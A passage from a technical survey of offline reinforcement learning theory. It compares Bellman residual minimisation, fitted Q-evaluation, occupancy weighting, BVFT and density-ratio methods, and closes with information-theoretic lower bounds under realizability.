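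Ordinary gradient descent with a small constant step size then drives the gradient to zero. In the tabular case, Lee and Yang prove that the loss falls geometrically and that the iterates converge to the softened fixed point. With function approximation, the loss remains nonconvex. Softening barely changes the false minimum at −0.385, because the two actions' estimated values differ there by 0.385, far more than a temperature of 0.01.

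Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, ask how much data this approach needs when the learner has only a fixed dataset. They use the subtraction method with an auxiliary function that predicts the expected softened value of the next state. Their algorithm alternates between a gradient step that lowers the loss for the value function and one that improves the auxiliary prediction, with small random batches of transitions. After $N$ steps on $n$ independent transitions, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times

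$$\frac1n+\frac1N .$$

If the auxiliary class is rich enough, this bounds the excess squared Bellman error. Otherwise, a mean squared prediction error of up to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{aux}}$ adds $\gamma^2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{aux}}$ to the bound. Chen and Jiang had already obtained a rate of about $1/n$ for an exact minimiser over a finite, complete class. Kang and Jang's result applies to the parameters that a gradient algorithm reaches.

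The main assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a constant $\kappa>0$ such that

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2^2\ge\kappa\,\big(L(\theta)-\min L\big)$$

for the loss $L$. It implies that every stationary point is a global minimum, even if the loss is not convex. The auxiliary problem must satisfy a similar condition, and the loss must grow at least quadratically away from its minimisers. The one-state problem with unequal data violates the first condition, since the gradient is zero at the false minimum. Kang and Jang rely on earlier work that established the condition for sufficiently wide neural networks near their initial parameters. Their theorem therefore gives a fast statistical rate for problems whose optimisation landscape is already known to be benign.

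### Small Bellman errors and inaccurate values

Even a perfect optimiser controls only the Bellman error, while the learner wants accurate values. For a fixed policy, the two are linked by an exact identity. At any pair, the Bellman error equals the value error minus $\gamma$ times the expected value error at the next pair. Adding these differences along a trajectory, with a discount at each step, cancels every value error except the one at the start. If $J_f(\pi)$ is the return that $f$ predicts and $d^\pi$ is the occupancy of $\pi$, then

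$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[f-T^\pi f\big].$$

If the density ratio between $d^\pi$ and the data distribution is at most $C_\pi$, the error in the predicted return is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi\,\mathcal E(f)}/(1-\gamma)$. A low loss therefore guarantees an accurate prediction of the return when the data cover the policy, but the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows or the coverage worsens.

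Scherrer compared residual minimisation with LSTD in policy evaluation when the class need not contain the true values. The guarantee for residual minimisation has no general counterpart for LSTD, whose error can grow without bound as the matrix it inverts approaches singularity. Yet LSTD can be more accurate. Suppose state Y leads to state X with reward 1, X ends the episode with reward 0, and there is no discounting. The class fixes the value of Y at 0 but allows any value $x$ at X. LSTD gives the correct value, $x=0$. With equal data from both states, residual minimisation minimises $x^2+(1+x)^2$ and returns $x=-0.5$, because making the value of X less accurate reduces the Bellman error at Y, where the value is fixed.

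Scherrer generated random chains with 2 to 30 states and linear classes of every possible dimension to see which behaviour is more common. The experiment covered 400 problems for each combination of sizes at each of four discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. LSTD was more accurate in more than half of the problems, but its errors were occasionally so large that residual minimisation had the smaller average error. Error bounds that do not depend on the rewards seldom predicted which method would be more accurate, except when the number of features was close to the number of states.

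In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) studied control instead. They searched over policies and compared maximising the average return directly with minimising $T^*V^\pi-V^\pi$, where $V^\pi$ is the exact value function of $\pi$. This residual is never negative, so they could average it without squaring, which avoided the double-sampling problem. They used 100 random problems with 30 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.99$, and computed all gradients exactly.

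When they sampled states from the occupancy of the optimal policy, the two methods performed equally well. They then mixed in more and more samples from a single starting state, which raised the concentrability coefficient from 1 to 25. The direct method was unaffected, but the residual method's error rose until the method hardly improved on the initial policy. The residual at a state is the gain from switching to the best action there. The gradient suggests that the method failed because a policy can reduce this gain by behaving worse in the states to which that action leads. If the data omit those states, the loss does not include the harm. Lee and Yang note that this objective differs from theirs because it is minimised over policies rather than value functions. The experiment therefore does not directly test methods that fit $Q^*$.

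*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* tested policy evaluation with neural networks on five simulated robot tasks. The dynamics and target policies were deterministic, so double sampling cannot explain poor results. It compared residual minimisation, FQE and Monte Carlo regression, which fits the observed returns directly.

One experiment used a single complete trajectory of 1,000 transitions from the target policy, so no relevant transition was missing. At $\gamma=0.99$, the average absolute value error on such a trajectory can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 times the average absolute Bellman error. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the three methods came out in opposite orders on the two measures:

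| Method | Average Bellman error | Average value error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| FQE | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

Residual minimisation left value errors of similar size and sign at successive states, and these errors largely cancel in the Bellman error. With a million transitions from the target policy, it was much more accurate, with value errors of at most 16 per cent of the average true value.

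It performed worse when the data came from a noisier policy. The next table shows results at the highest noise level, where half the actions were uniformly random and the rest had Gaussian noise. The value errors are fractions of the average true value.

| Task | Residual: squared Bellman error | Residual: value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
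| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

FQE was more accurate in every task, although its squared Bellman error was more than a hundred times larger. The target policy's next action is almost never in the noisy data, so no observed reward determines its value. Residual minimisation can adjust that value to match the estimate for the current action, which satisfies the Bellman equation without making either value correct. FQE cannot do this because it holds the target fixed during each fit. It has to generalise from similar actions, and its errors also grew with the noise in most tasks. Residual minimisation typically learned values closer to the noisy policy's than to the target policy's.

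With continuous actions and a deterministic target policy, the density ratio $C_\pi$ is infinite, so the guarantee based on coverage does not apply and these results do not contradict it. The paper concludes that the Bellman error can be a usable objective on data from the target policy. For the 60 functions trained by residual minimisation on each task, the correlation between Bellman error and value error on such data ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. On slightly noisy data, the correlation for the same functions was negative in all five tasks. Comparing Bellman errors across algorithms is unreliable even with data from the target policy, as the HalfCheetah trajectory shows.

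*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* accepts this criticism and uses it to motivate critic-weighted averages. Because these averages keep the sign of the Bellman error, they help with errors that look small under the squared loss. If a critic equals the density ratio between the policy's occupancy and the data, the weighted average equals $1-\gamma$ times the error in the predicted return. But no critic can weight a transition that is missing from the data. To determine the missing values, the learner needs either more data or a function class that ties them to values it can observe.

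## Conditions that can replace Bellman completeness

Realizability is not enough for every problem, even with broad coverage, but conditions other than completeness can supplement it. The alternatives are to limit how far Bellman updates can be from $F$, change the regression weights, place stronger requirements on the data, or give the learner a second function class.

### Incompleteness that shrinks near the solution

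The minimax loss with $G=F$ does not measure the part of the Bellman error that $F$ cannot fit. Standard analyses bound that part by the inherent Bellman error, which leaves an error floor. Zanette removes the floor by using the refined inherent Bellman error introduced earlier, which considers only functions whose Bellman error is at most $r$ and therefore shrinks near the solution.

As a function of $r$, Zanette calls it the incompleteness function:

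$$\mathcal I(r)=\sup_{f\in F:\ \|f-Tf\|_{2,\mu}\le r}\ \inf_{g\in F}\|g-Tf\|_{2,\mu}.$$

It grows with $r$ and approaches the inherent Bellman error for large $r$. If $F$ is realizable, $\mathcal I(0)=0$. For policy evaluation with a realizable linear class, $\mathcal I(r)$ is a straight line, because doubling $f-Q^\pi$ doubles both norms. For other classes, Zanette bounds it by a line with slope

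$$\beta=\sup_{f\in F}\ \inf_{g\in F}\frac{\|g-Tf\|_{2,\mu}}{\|f-Tf\|_{2,\mu}}.$$

This slope is the largest fraction of the Bellman error that $F$ can miss. It is 0 under completeness and never exceeds 1.

Let $\hat f$ minimise the minimax loss on $n$ independent transitions, with values scaled to be at most 1. Zanette proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a universal constant,

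$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $C$ is the refined coverage coefficient, which compares Bellman errors instead of densities. Incompleteness multiplies the number of samples required by $1/(1-\beta)^2$ but adds no floor to the bound, so Jiang and Xie describe the condition as a multiplicative form of approximate completeness.

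The proof uses $\beta$ twice. By definition, the loss subtracts at most $\beta^2\|f-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2$, so it is at least

$$(1-\beta^2)\,\|f-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2\ \ge\ (1-\beta)\,\|f-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2 .$$

A small loss therefore implies a small Bellman error, which under coverage implies an accurate return. The step from loss to Bellman error contributes a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\beta}$. A second such factor comes from sampling noise, which scales with the Bellman error and can be large compared with the loss when $\beta$ is near 1.

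The two-state counterexample with equal shares of data shows how $\beta$ relates to divergence.

| $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | $1/(1-\beta)$ | FQE factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.868 | 7.6 | 0.84 |
| 5/6 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.976 | 42 | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.903 | 10 | 1.188 |

At $\gamma=0.9$ FQE diverges even though $\beta$ is below 1, which means the minimiser of the loss is accurate with enough data. At $\gamma=0.99$ FQE diverges faster, even though $\beta$ is lower. The slope $\beta$ measures how well the loss identifies the true value function, not whether an iteration will converge to it. Zanette's bound covers FQE and other temporal-difference methods only when they converge, and it doesn't provide an efficient way to find the minimiser for a general function class.

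The bound can also be very loose. Zanette's proof bounds the largest ratio of squared return error to loss, then replaces that ratio with the product $C/((1-\gamma)^2(1-\beta))$, which is easier to interpret. In the counterexample with $\gamma=0.9$ and a policy that starts in state 1, the ratio is 62.5 and the product is about 1,235.

Nonlinear classes with the same inherent Bellman error can have very different slopes $\beta$. In the earlier two-step problem, the classes $\{(1,1),(0,5)\}$ and $\{(1,1),(5,5)\}$ both have an inherent Bellman error of 4 in the maximum norm. With equal data from both states, $\beta$ is 0.62 for the first class, which multiplies the error bound by 2.7. For the second class, $\beta$ is 1, because $(1,1)$ and $(5,5)$ fit the update of $(5,5)$ equally well. $\beta$ is also 1 whenever the projected equation has a false solution. Zanette's argument extends to control,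 but in the one-state control problem the false fixed point at $\theta=-0.174$ makes $\beta$ equal to 1 and the bound infinite.

### Weighting the regression by the policy's occupancy

Another approach changes the iteration itself by weighting the transitions. FQE converges when the data follow the policy's stationary distribution, and suitable weights can make an offline dataset approximate such a distribution. Van der Laan and Kallus build their weights from a discounted occupancy. They write its discount as $\beta$, which is unrelated to the slope that Zanette denotes by the same symbol.

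Draw a state from the data and an action from $\pi$, then follow $\pi$, stopping at each step with probability $1-\beta$. Let $d_\beta$ be the distribution of the state-action pair where this process stops, $\xi$ the distribution of its first pair, and $d_\beta P_\pi$ the distribution one step after $d_\beta$. Then

$$d_\beta=(1-\beta)\,\xi+\beta\,d_\beta P_\pi .$$

Occupancy-weighted FQE multiplies each squared error in the regression by $w=d_\beta/\mu$ and changes nothing else.

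The balance equation is all that the contraction proof needs. Since $\xi$ is non-negative, $d_\beta P_\pi$ is at most $d_\beta/\beta$ at every pair. With $h=f-g$, the argument for stationary data then goes through with one extra factor:

$$\|T^\pi f-T^\pi g\|_{2,d_\beta}^2\le\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_{d_\beta P_\pi}[h^2]\le\frac{\gamma^2}{\beta}\,\|h\|_{2,d_\beta}^2 .$$

So $T^\pi$ contracts by $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$ whenever $\beta>\gamma^2$. Projection onto a closed convex class $F$ in the same norm does not increase this factor, so the projected operator has a unique fixed point, which is $Q^\pi$ if $F$ contains $Q^\pi$.

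In the two-state counterexample, let $\gamma=\beta=0.99$ and let the process restart in each state equally often. The process is in state 1 only if it starts there and stops at once, so state 1 gets $0.01\times0.5=0.005$ of the total weight. The factor per round falls from 1.188 to about 0.991, slightly better than the guaranteed $\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.995$. But transitions from state 1 have weight 0.01 and those from state 2 have weight 1.99, so the effective sample size is about half the original.

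A larger $\beta$ brings the contraction factor closer to $\gamma$ but also makes the weights more variable, because the process moves further from the data before it stops. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest $\beta=\gamma$ as the default.

If $Q^\pi$ lies outside $F$, the error of the fixed point is at most $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta)$ times the distance from $Q^\pi$ to $F$. With $\beta=\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 19.5. For linear classes, the Pythagorean argument from the stationary case reduces it to 3.2.

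The predicted return can be exact even then. Suppose $\beta=\gamma$, the process restarts from the policy's own initial distribution, and adding a constant to any function in $F$ gives another function in $F$. At the fixed point, no added constant improves the fit, so the Bellman error averages to zero under the occupancy. That average is $1-\gamma$ times the error in the predicted return, so the error in the predicted return is also zero.

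The convexity assumption matters because projecting onto a non-convex class can increase the distance between functions. Suppose a single state returns to itself with reward 0, $\gamma=0.9$, and $F$ contains only the values 0 and 1. The true value is 0, so the class is realizable, and the data match the policy perfectly. But if FQE starts at 1, its target is 0.9, the closest member of $F$ is 1, and the estimate never changes. Standard neural networks of a fixed width form non-convex classes, so the theorem does not cover them.

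### Learning the weights from data

The true weights depend on the transition probabilities, so the learner has to estimate them. An error in the weights matters only where the regression cannot fit its target. If $F$ contains the target, the same function minimises the squared error under any positive weights. The harm in one round therefore depends on the product

$$\Big(\frac{\hat w}{w}-1\Big)\big(T^\pi f-\Pi T^\pi f\big),$$

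where $\hat w$ is the estimated weight and $\Pi$ the weighted projection. Completeness makes the second factor zero everywhere. Realizability makes it zero at $Q^\pi$, so the effect of bad weights fades as the estimate improves.

The finite-sample theorem of van der Laan and Kallus has this structure. Write $\bar\gamma=\gamma/\sqrt\beta$ and let $\hat f$ be the fixed point with exact weights. When $F$ is realizable, the error after $K$ rounds is, with high probability, at most

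$$\Big(\frac{1+\bar\gamma}{2}\Big)^K\|f_0-\hat f\|_{2,d_\beta}+c_1\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}+c_2\,\varepsilon_w^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

For a linear class with $d$ features, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}$ is about $\sqrt{\kappa d/n}$ up to logarithms, where $\kappa$ bounds the weights, and $\varepsilon_w$ is the relative error of the weights. The exponent depends on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This number is larger when a misfit that is small on average must also be small everywhere. For smooth functions $\alpha$ can be one half, in which case a weight error of 0.1 contributes about 0.01, up to the constant. For linear classes the last term disappears, but weight errors still move the contraction factor closer to 1.

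Ordinary FQE amounts to estimating every weight as 1, so its $\varepsilon_w$ is the mismatch between the policy and the data. This error does not shrink as the dataset grows.

The accuracy required of the weights depends on the horizon. If every estimated weight is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the truth and $\beta=\gamma$, contraction is guaranteed when $\varepsilon<(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. This limit is about 5 per cent at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.5 per cent at $\gamma=0.99$. Some problems allow much larger errors. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.99$, FQE would not diverge until the weighted share of state 1 was nearly eight times too large.

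The authors estimate the weights with their own method, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE). It starts with equal weights. Each round moves the weighted data one step forward under $\pi$, mixes in a fraction $1-\beta$ of restarts, and fits new weights that make the original data resemble the mixture. Each round is also a contraction, in a measure of distance related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true ratio is bounded above and away from zero, and the class of candidate ratios contains it, the estimated weights converge to the true ones. Realizability of $Q^\pi$ and of the ratio is then enough for FQE to find $Q^\pi$.

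Two experiments used exact weights. In a version of Baird's seven-state counterexample, weighted FQE stayed stable as the data moved away from the target policy, while ordinary FQE slowed down or diverged. In randomly generated problems with 100 states and five features that could represent $Q^\pi$ but were not complete, ordinary FQE diverged at high discount factors, and weighting prevented this.

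The test with learned weights gave a smaller benefit. On 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions from a noisy pole-balancing task, weighting reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15, and it helped in 44 of the 50. Rewards in this task go up to 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.98, so returns can reach 150. Both versions computed the fixed point directly instead of iterating, so the comparison measures the accuracy of the fixed point and doesn't test whether weighting prevents divergence.

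### Softened control and a falling temperature

In control, the right weights depend on the optimal policy, which the learner is still looking for. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, get around this by softening the maximum. With a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and temperature $\lambda$, the value of a state becomes

$$V_f(s)=\lambda\ln\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\big(f(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

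The derivative of $V_f(s)$ with respect to $f(s,a)$ is the probability of $a$ under the softmax policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp(f(s,a)/\lambda)$. Near the soft-optimal value function $Q_\lambda$, the softened Bellman operator therefore behaves like policy evaluation for the soft-optimal policy. Weighting the projection by that policy's occupancy should then make the projected update a contraction, at least locally.

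The size of the region follows from how fast the softmax policy changes. Suppose that the current estimate $f$ and the estimate $f_0$ that determined the weights both lie within $D$ of $Q_\lambda$ at every pair. By the mean value theorem, $V_f-V_{Q_\lambda}$ at each state is an average of $f-Q_\lambda$ under the softmax policy of some function between the two. That function differs from $f_0$ by at most $2D$, so its action probabilities are at most $e^{4D/\lambda}$ times those behind the weights. With an occupancy discount of $\gamma$, the contraction factor is then at most

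$$\sqrt{\gamma\,e^{4D/\lambda}} ,$$

which is below 1 if $D<\tfrac14\lambda\ln(1/\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this means starting within 2.6 per cent of the temperature from the solution.

The contraction controls an average error, but $D$ is a maximum, so the theorem assumes that the maximum difference between any two functions in $F$ is at most a constant times the $\alpha$-th power of their average difference. If $F$ is convex and contains $Q_\lambda$, the iteration then converges geometrically from any start within a radius of order $\lambda^{1/\alpha}$.

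Annealing removes the need for a good initial estimate. At a high enough temperature, the softmax policy hardly depends on $f$, and the update contracts over the whole class. The learner runs several regressions at that temperature, lowers it a little, re-estimates the weights for its new softmax policy, and continues from its current estimate. A change of $\Delta$ in temperature moves the soft-optimal function by at most $\gamma L\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ is the largest value of $\ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With small enough steps and enough regressions at each temperature, every stage starts inside the region where its update contracts.

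For exact convergence, $F$ must contain the soft-optimal function only at the final temperature, but it must come close to the soft-optimal functions at the other temperatures. The one-state control problem with rewards −0.8 and 0.2 shows why. With a uniform reference policy, the soft-optimal values at very high temperatures are close to −3.5 and −2.5, and every function $(\theta,2\theta)$ misses at least one of them by about 1.5 or more. At these temperatures, the iteration settles near $\theta=-0.42$ from every start. Negative parameters favour action 1, and the update then keeps $\theta$ negative at every lower temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, $\theta$ moves to about −3.6, where the greedy policy always takes the wrong action. Annealing fails here even though the class contains $Q^*$ and weighted FQI without annealing would converge to $Q^*$ from a start near $\theta=1$.

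To solve the original problem, the learner can stop lowering the temperature while it is still positive and switch to the ordinary maximum, recomputing the weights after every round. This requires $Q^*\in F$ and few near-ties, meaning that the probability that the best action leads the second-best by less than $u$ must fall at least as fast as $u^b$ as $u$ shrinks, with $\alpha(1+b/2)>1$. If the switch happens close enough to $Q^*$, each later round multiplies the error by at most $(1+\sqrt\gamma)/2$.

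van der Laan and Kallus tested the two ingredients separately on small random problems with $\gamma=0.95$. They cooled in only three steps, from 0.8 to 0.03, far faster than the theorem allows. In a problem with six states, ordinary soft FQI fell into a two-step cycle even with unlimited data, and the weighted version converged. In another with ten states, weighted iteration at the lowest temperature failed from 190 of 4,096 starting points, while annealing succeeded from all of them.

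Estimated weights were less reliable. On samples of 20,000 transitions from the ten-state problem, FQI with FORE weights reached the target in 6 per cent of runs without annealing and 100 per cent with it. Unweighted FQI reached the target in every run.

On a continuous pole-balancing task, tempering gave the best results. It raises the estimated weights to a power below 1 to reduce the largest ones. The table shows the change in discounted return relative to unweighted annealed FQI, averaged over 100 datasets.

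| Power applied to the weights | Change in return |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.37 |
| 0.2 | +5.14 |
| 0.5 | +6.88 |
| 1 | −16.17 |

The theory requires untempered weights, but they gave much worse results than using no weights. With 25,000 transitions, the harm from noise in the largest weights evidently exceeded the benefit of the better norm.

### Comparing candidates two at a time

Chen and Jiang (2019) conjectured that no algorithm could learn $Q^*$ from a reasonable amount of exploratory data under realizability alone. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) presents an algorithm that can, although it needs a stronger form of exploration. The algorithm, Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), compares the candidates in $F$ in pairs, building a new function class for each comparison.

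BVFT compares two candidates $f$ and $f'$ by putting state-action pairs in the same group when $f$ takes the same value on them and $f'$ does too. It then uses the class of all functions that are constant within each group. A least-squares fit in this class averages the targets in each group, so it is an averager in Gordon's sense. Applying the Bellman operator and then this fit is therefore a contraction in the maximum norm. If one of the candidates is $Q^*$, the class contains $Q^*$, which is then the only fixed point of the combined operator.

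Write $\Pi_{f,f'}$ for the fit. The score of $f$ is its worst result against any opponent,

$$\max_{f'\in F}\ \|f-\Pi_{f,f'}T^*f\|_{2,\mu},$$

and BVFT returns the candidate with the lowest score. $Q^*$ scores zero, because every class built from it represents it exactly. Any other candidate has to face $Q^*$ at some point, and in that comparison the contraction gives

$$\|f-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{\|f-\Pi_{f,Q^*}T^*f\|_\infty}{1-\gamma} .$$

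A wrong candidate therefore cannot hide its error, and the learner need not know which opponent exposed it.

In the two-step problem with candidates $(1,1)$ and $(5,5)$ and three quarters of the data from A, FQI could stay at the wrong candidate, $(5,5)$, forever. BVFT puts A and B in one group because both candidates are constant. The update of $(5,5)$ is $(5,1)$, whose weighted average is 4, so $(5,5)$ has a discrepancy of 1. BVFT selects $(1,1)$, which has a discrepancy of zero.

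Real-valued candidates rarely agree exactly, so the algorithm first rounds their values. Rounding to 1 per cent of the range produces at most about 10,000 groups for each pair of candidates, however many states there are. A finer grid requires more data because there are more groups and each average has to be more precise. For a rounding error of $\varepsilon$, the number of groups and the number of transitions needed per group both grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which suggests a total of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ transitions.

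The main drawback of BVFT is that it needs a stronger coverage assumption. Averaging within groups creates an altered environment, as in Gordon's analysis, and its trajectories can go where no policy in the real environment goes. Data that cover every real policy are therefore not enough, so BVFT requires that, from any state-action pair, the probability of moving to $s'$ is at most a constant $C$ times the share of $s'$ in the data. Averaging preserves this property. But if transitions are deterministic, every state that some action leads to must make up at least $1/C$ of the data, so there can be at most $C$ such states. Chen and Jiang, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, describe the assumption as even stronger than covering all policies.

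BVFT also has to enumerate the function class, so it can't be used to train a neural network. Xie and Jiang propose it for model selection among a short list of value functions that other methods have already produced, where twenty trained networks require only 190 pairings.

### Classes that contain the density ratio

The last alternative uses the critic-weighted loss from the previous section, with a class $W$ of critics that contains the density ratio $w^\pi=d^\pi/\mu$. The learner looks for the $f$ that minimises

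$$\max_{w\in W}\ \Big|\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,(f-T^\pi f)(s,a)\big]\Big| .$$

$Q^\pi$ makes this objective zero, so with unlimited data the minimiser does too. Since $w^\pi$ is one of the critics, the predicted return is then exact. This result requires no condition on Bellman updates.

The ratio makes it possible to determine $\theta$ in the two-state example at $\gamma=5/6$. LSTD and the minimax loss with $G=F$ could not do so, because the Bellman errors $-\tfrac23\theta$ and $\tfrac13\theta$ cancel when weighted by the features 1 and 2. A policy starting in state 1 has occupancy $\tfrac16$ in state 1 and $\tfrac56$ in state 2. Under those weights the errors average to $\tfrac16\theta$, which is zero only at the correct value, $\theta=0$.

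This guarantee covers only the predicted return, not the value function. Occupancy-weighted FQE with FORE draws a stronger conclusion from similar assumptions, since it recovers $Q^\pi$ itself in the weighted norm. van der Laan and Kallus also combine the two estimates. Adding to $J_f(\pi)$ the correction

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[\hat w\,(T^\pi f-f)\big]$$

gives an estimate of the return whose bias is at most a constant times the product of the error in $\hat w$ and the error in $f$. It is exact if either one is correct.

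Zanette doubts that designers often know enough to choose $W$. The ratio depends on the dynamics, the policy and the way the data were collected, and a class that suits one dataset may not suit another. Where designers lack this knowledge, Zanette expects methods that use $F$ alone to remain the usual choice.

For control, applying the evaluation method to every candidate policy would require $F$ to contain each policy's value function and $W$ to contain each policy's ratio. Chen and Jiang need only $Q^*\in F$ and the ratio of one optimal policy, $w^*\in W$, with data that cover that policy. In problems with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm keeps every $f$ whose average Bellman error is small at every step under all weightings in $W$. It then picks the one whose predicted optimal return is lowest.

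The prediction is accurate for two reasons. $Q^*$ passes the test, so the lowest prediction is at most the true optimal return $v^*$. It also cannot be much lower. One of the weightings is $w^*$, so the average Bellman errors along the optimal policy's path are small, and summing them shows that $f$ predicts at least about $v^*$. If the ratios in $W$ are at most $C$, estimating $v^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ takes a total of

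$$\frac{8\,C^2H^5\ln(2|F||W|H/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions. With ten steps, $C=10$, a thousand functions in each class and $\delta=0.05$, an accuracy of a tenth of the largest possible return takes about 1.6 billion.

Knowing the optimal return does not guarantee a good policy. In Chen and Jiang's counterexample, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0, but the data contain only the left branch. A function that assigns both branches a value of 1 predicts the optimal return correctly and has no Bellman error on the data, but its greedy policy can break the tie by going right and earn 0.

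Chen and Jiang exclude such ties by assuming that the best action in every state beats the second-best by at least a known gap. The algorithm first discards every function with a smaller gap between its two highest values. If a remaining function assigns its highest value to a non-optimal action somewhere along the optimal policy's path, that value must exceed the one it assigns to the optimal action by at least the gap, which raises its predicted return. Since the algorithm picks a function whose predicted return is at most $v^*$, such disagreements must be rare. If the Bellman errors along the path add up to 0.01 and the gap is 0.1, the learned policy leaves the optimal path with probability at most 10 per cent. If the gap is unknown, the learner needs a small amount of online interaction to choose it.

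## Problems that no algorithm can solve from realizability alone

The failures described so far are specific to particular methods. FQE diverges in the two-state counterexample, but a learner that keeps a separate value for each state solves that problem from a few transitions. Chen and Jiang point out that divergence examples cannot show that realizability is too weak, because another algorithm might succeed. Showing that every algorithm fails requires an information-theoretic lower bound. The usual proof constructs two families of problems that require different answers but generate almost the same data. A learner that cannot tell the families apart does badly on at least one of them, however it processes the data.

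### A conjecture and what its proof would need

Concentrability requires the data to cover every state-action pair that any policy reaches. In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that, under both realizability and concentrability, no algorithm can always find a good policy from a number of transitions polynomial in the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, the concentrability coefficient $C$, $\ln|F|$ and the inverse of the accuracy.

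They could not prove it, but they showed that the hard problems would need a huge number of possible environments and a huge number of states. Under their construction from a list of candidate models, the number of transitions a learner needs is proportional only to the logarithm of the list's length, so even an exponentially long list does not make a problem hard. With few states and evenly spread data, the learner can merge states whenever every function in $F$ gives them the same values, then solve the resulting table. Since $Q^*$ is in $F$, this never merges states with different optimal values, and the table's solution approaches $Q^*$ as the data grow.

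### Errors that grow at every step

One-step linear regression predicts well at any test point if the class is realizable and the features in the data are well spread, meaning that no eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is close to zero. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that these two conditions are not enough when the problem has many steps.

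The problem has $H$ levels and no discounting. With $d$ features and $m=d/2$, each level contains $m$ ordinary states and one special state. Action 1 always leads to the special state of the next level, while action 2 leads from an ordinary state to its counterpart in the next level. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. The feature vector of each ordinary state-action pair is its own unit vector. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the $m$ vectors for action 1, divided by $\sqrt m$ to give it length 1. The data contain all ordinary pairs equally often and no pairs from special states, so $\Sigma_{\mathrm{cov}}=I/d$, the best possible spread for vectors of length at most 1.

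By linearity, if action 1 has value $q$ in every ordinary state of a level, the special state of that level must have value $\sqrt m\,q$. Before the last level, action 1 gives no reward in an ordinary state, so $q$ is the value of the next special state. Values therefore grow by a factor of $\sqrt m$ with each level back from the end. The special states' rewards account for the differences, but the data never include them. In the last level, rewards in the ordinary states are $+1$ or $-1$ with mean $r_0$, so the special state in the first level has value $r_0\,m^{H/2}$.

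Now compare $r_0=0$ with $r_0=m^{-H/2}$. The first special state is worth 0 in one case and 1 in the other, under every policy. The data differ only in the mean of the last rewards, and detecting such a small difference takes on the order of

$$m^H=(d/2)^H$$

samples. With 8 features and 10 levels, the problem has just 50 states, but the learner has to distinguish a mean reward of 0 from one of 0.001, which takes about a million samples. With 20 levels it takes about a trillion. The class is realizable for every policy throughout.

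The difficulty for FQE is that regression errors grow from level to level. With 8 features, 10 levels and a million transitions per level, the regression in the last level typically gets the special state's value wrong by about 0.003. In the level before, FQE copies that error to action 1 in all four ordinary states, and the linear fit doubles it at the special state. After nine doublings the error is about 1.4, while the quantity being estimated is either 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased but its variance is exponential in $H$. Their upper bound for FQE contains the product, over all levels, of a coefficient that compares the features one step ahead with those in the data. In this problem each coefficient is at least $m$.

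The result extends to control. If the learner first chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, it has to determine whether the hard problem is worth 0 or 1.

This does not prove the conjecture, because the data omit states that every policy visits, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. The transitions are also deterministic. With deterministic transitions, the double-sampling problem does not arise, and minimising the Bellman error succeeds under realizability and concentrability, so a proof of the conjecture needs random transitions.

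### Data from states that no policy reaches

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved the conjecture with a problem that contains only one real decision. In the start state, action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random state from a hidden subset of a large set of intermediate states. Foster and colleagues call the states in this subset planted. A planted state leads to X with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state, which no policy can reach, leads to Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. The process then stays in that state forever, earning 1 per step in X, 0 in Y and $\alpha/\beta$ in Z.

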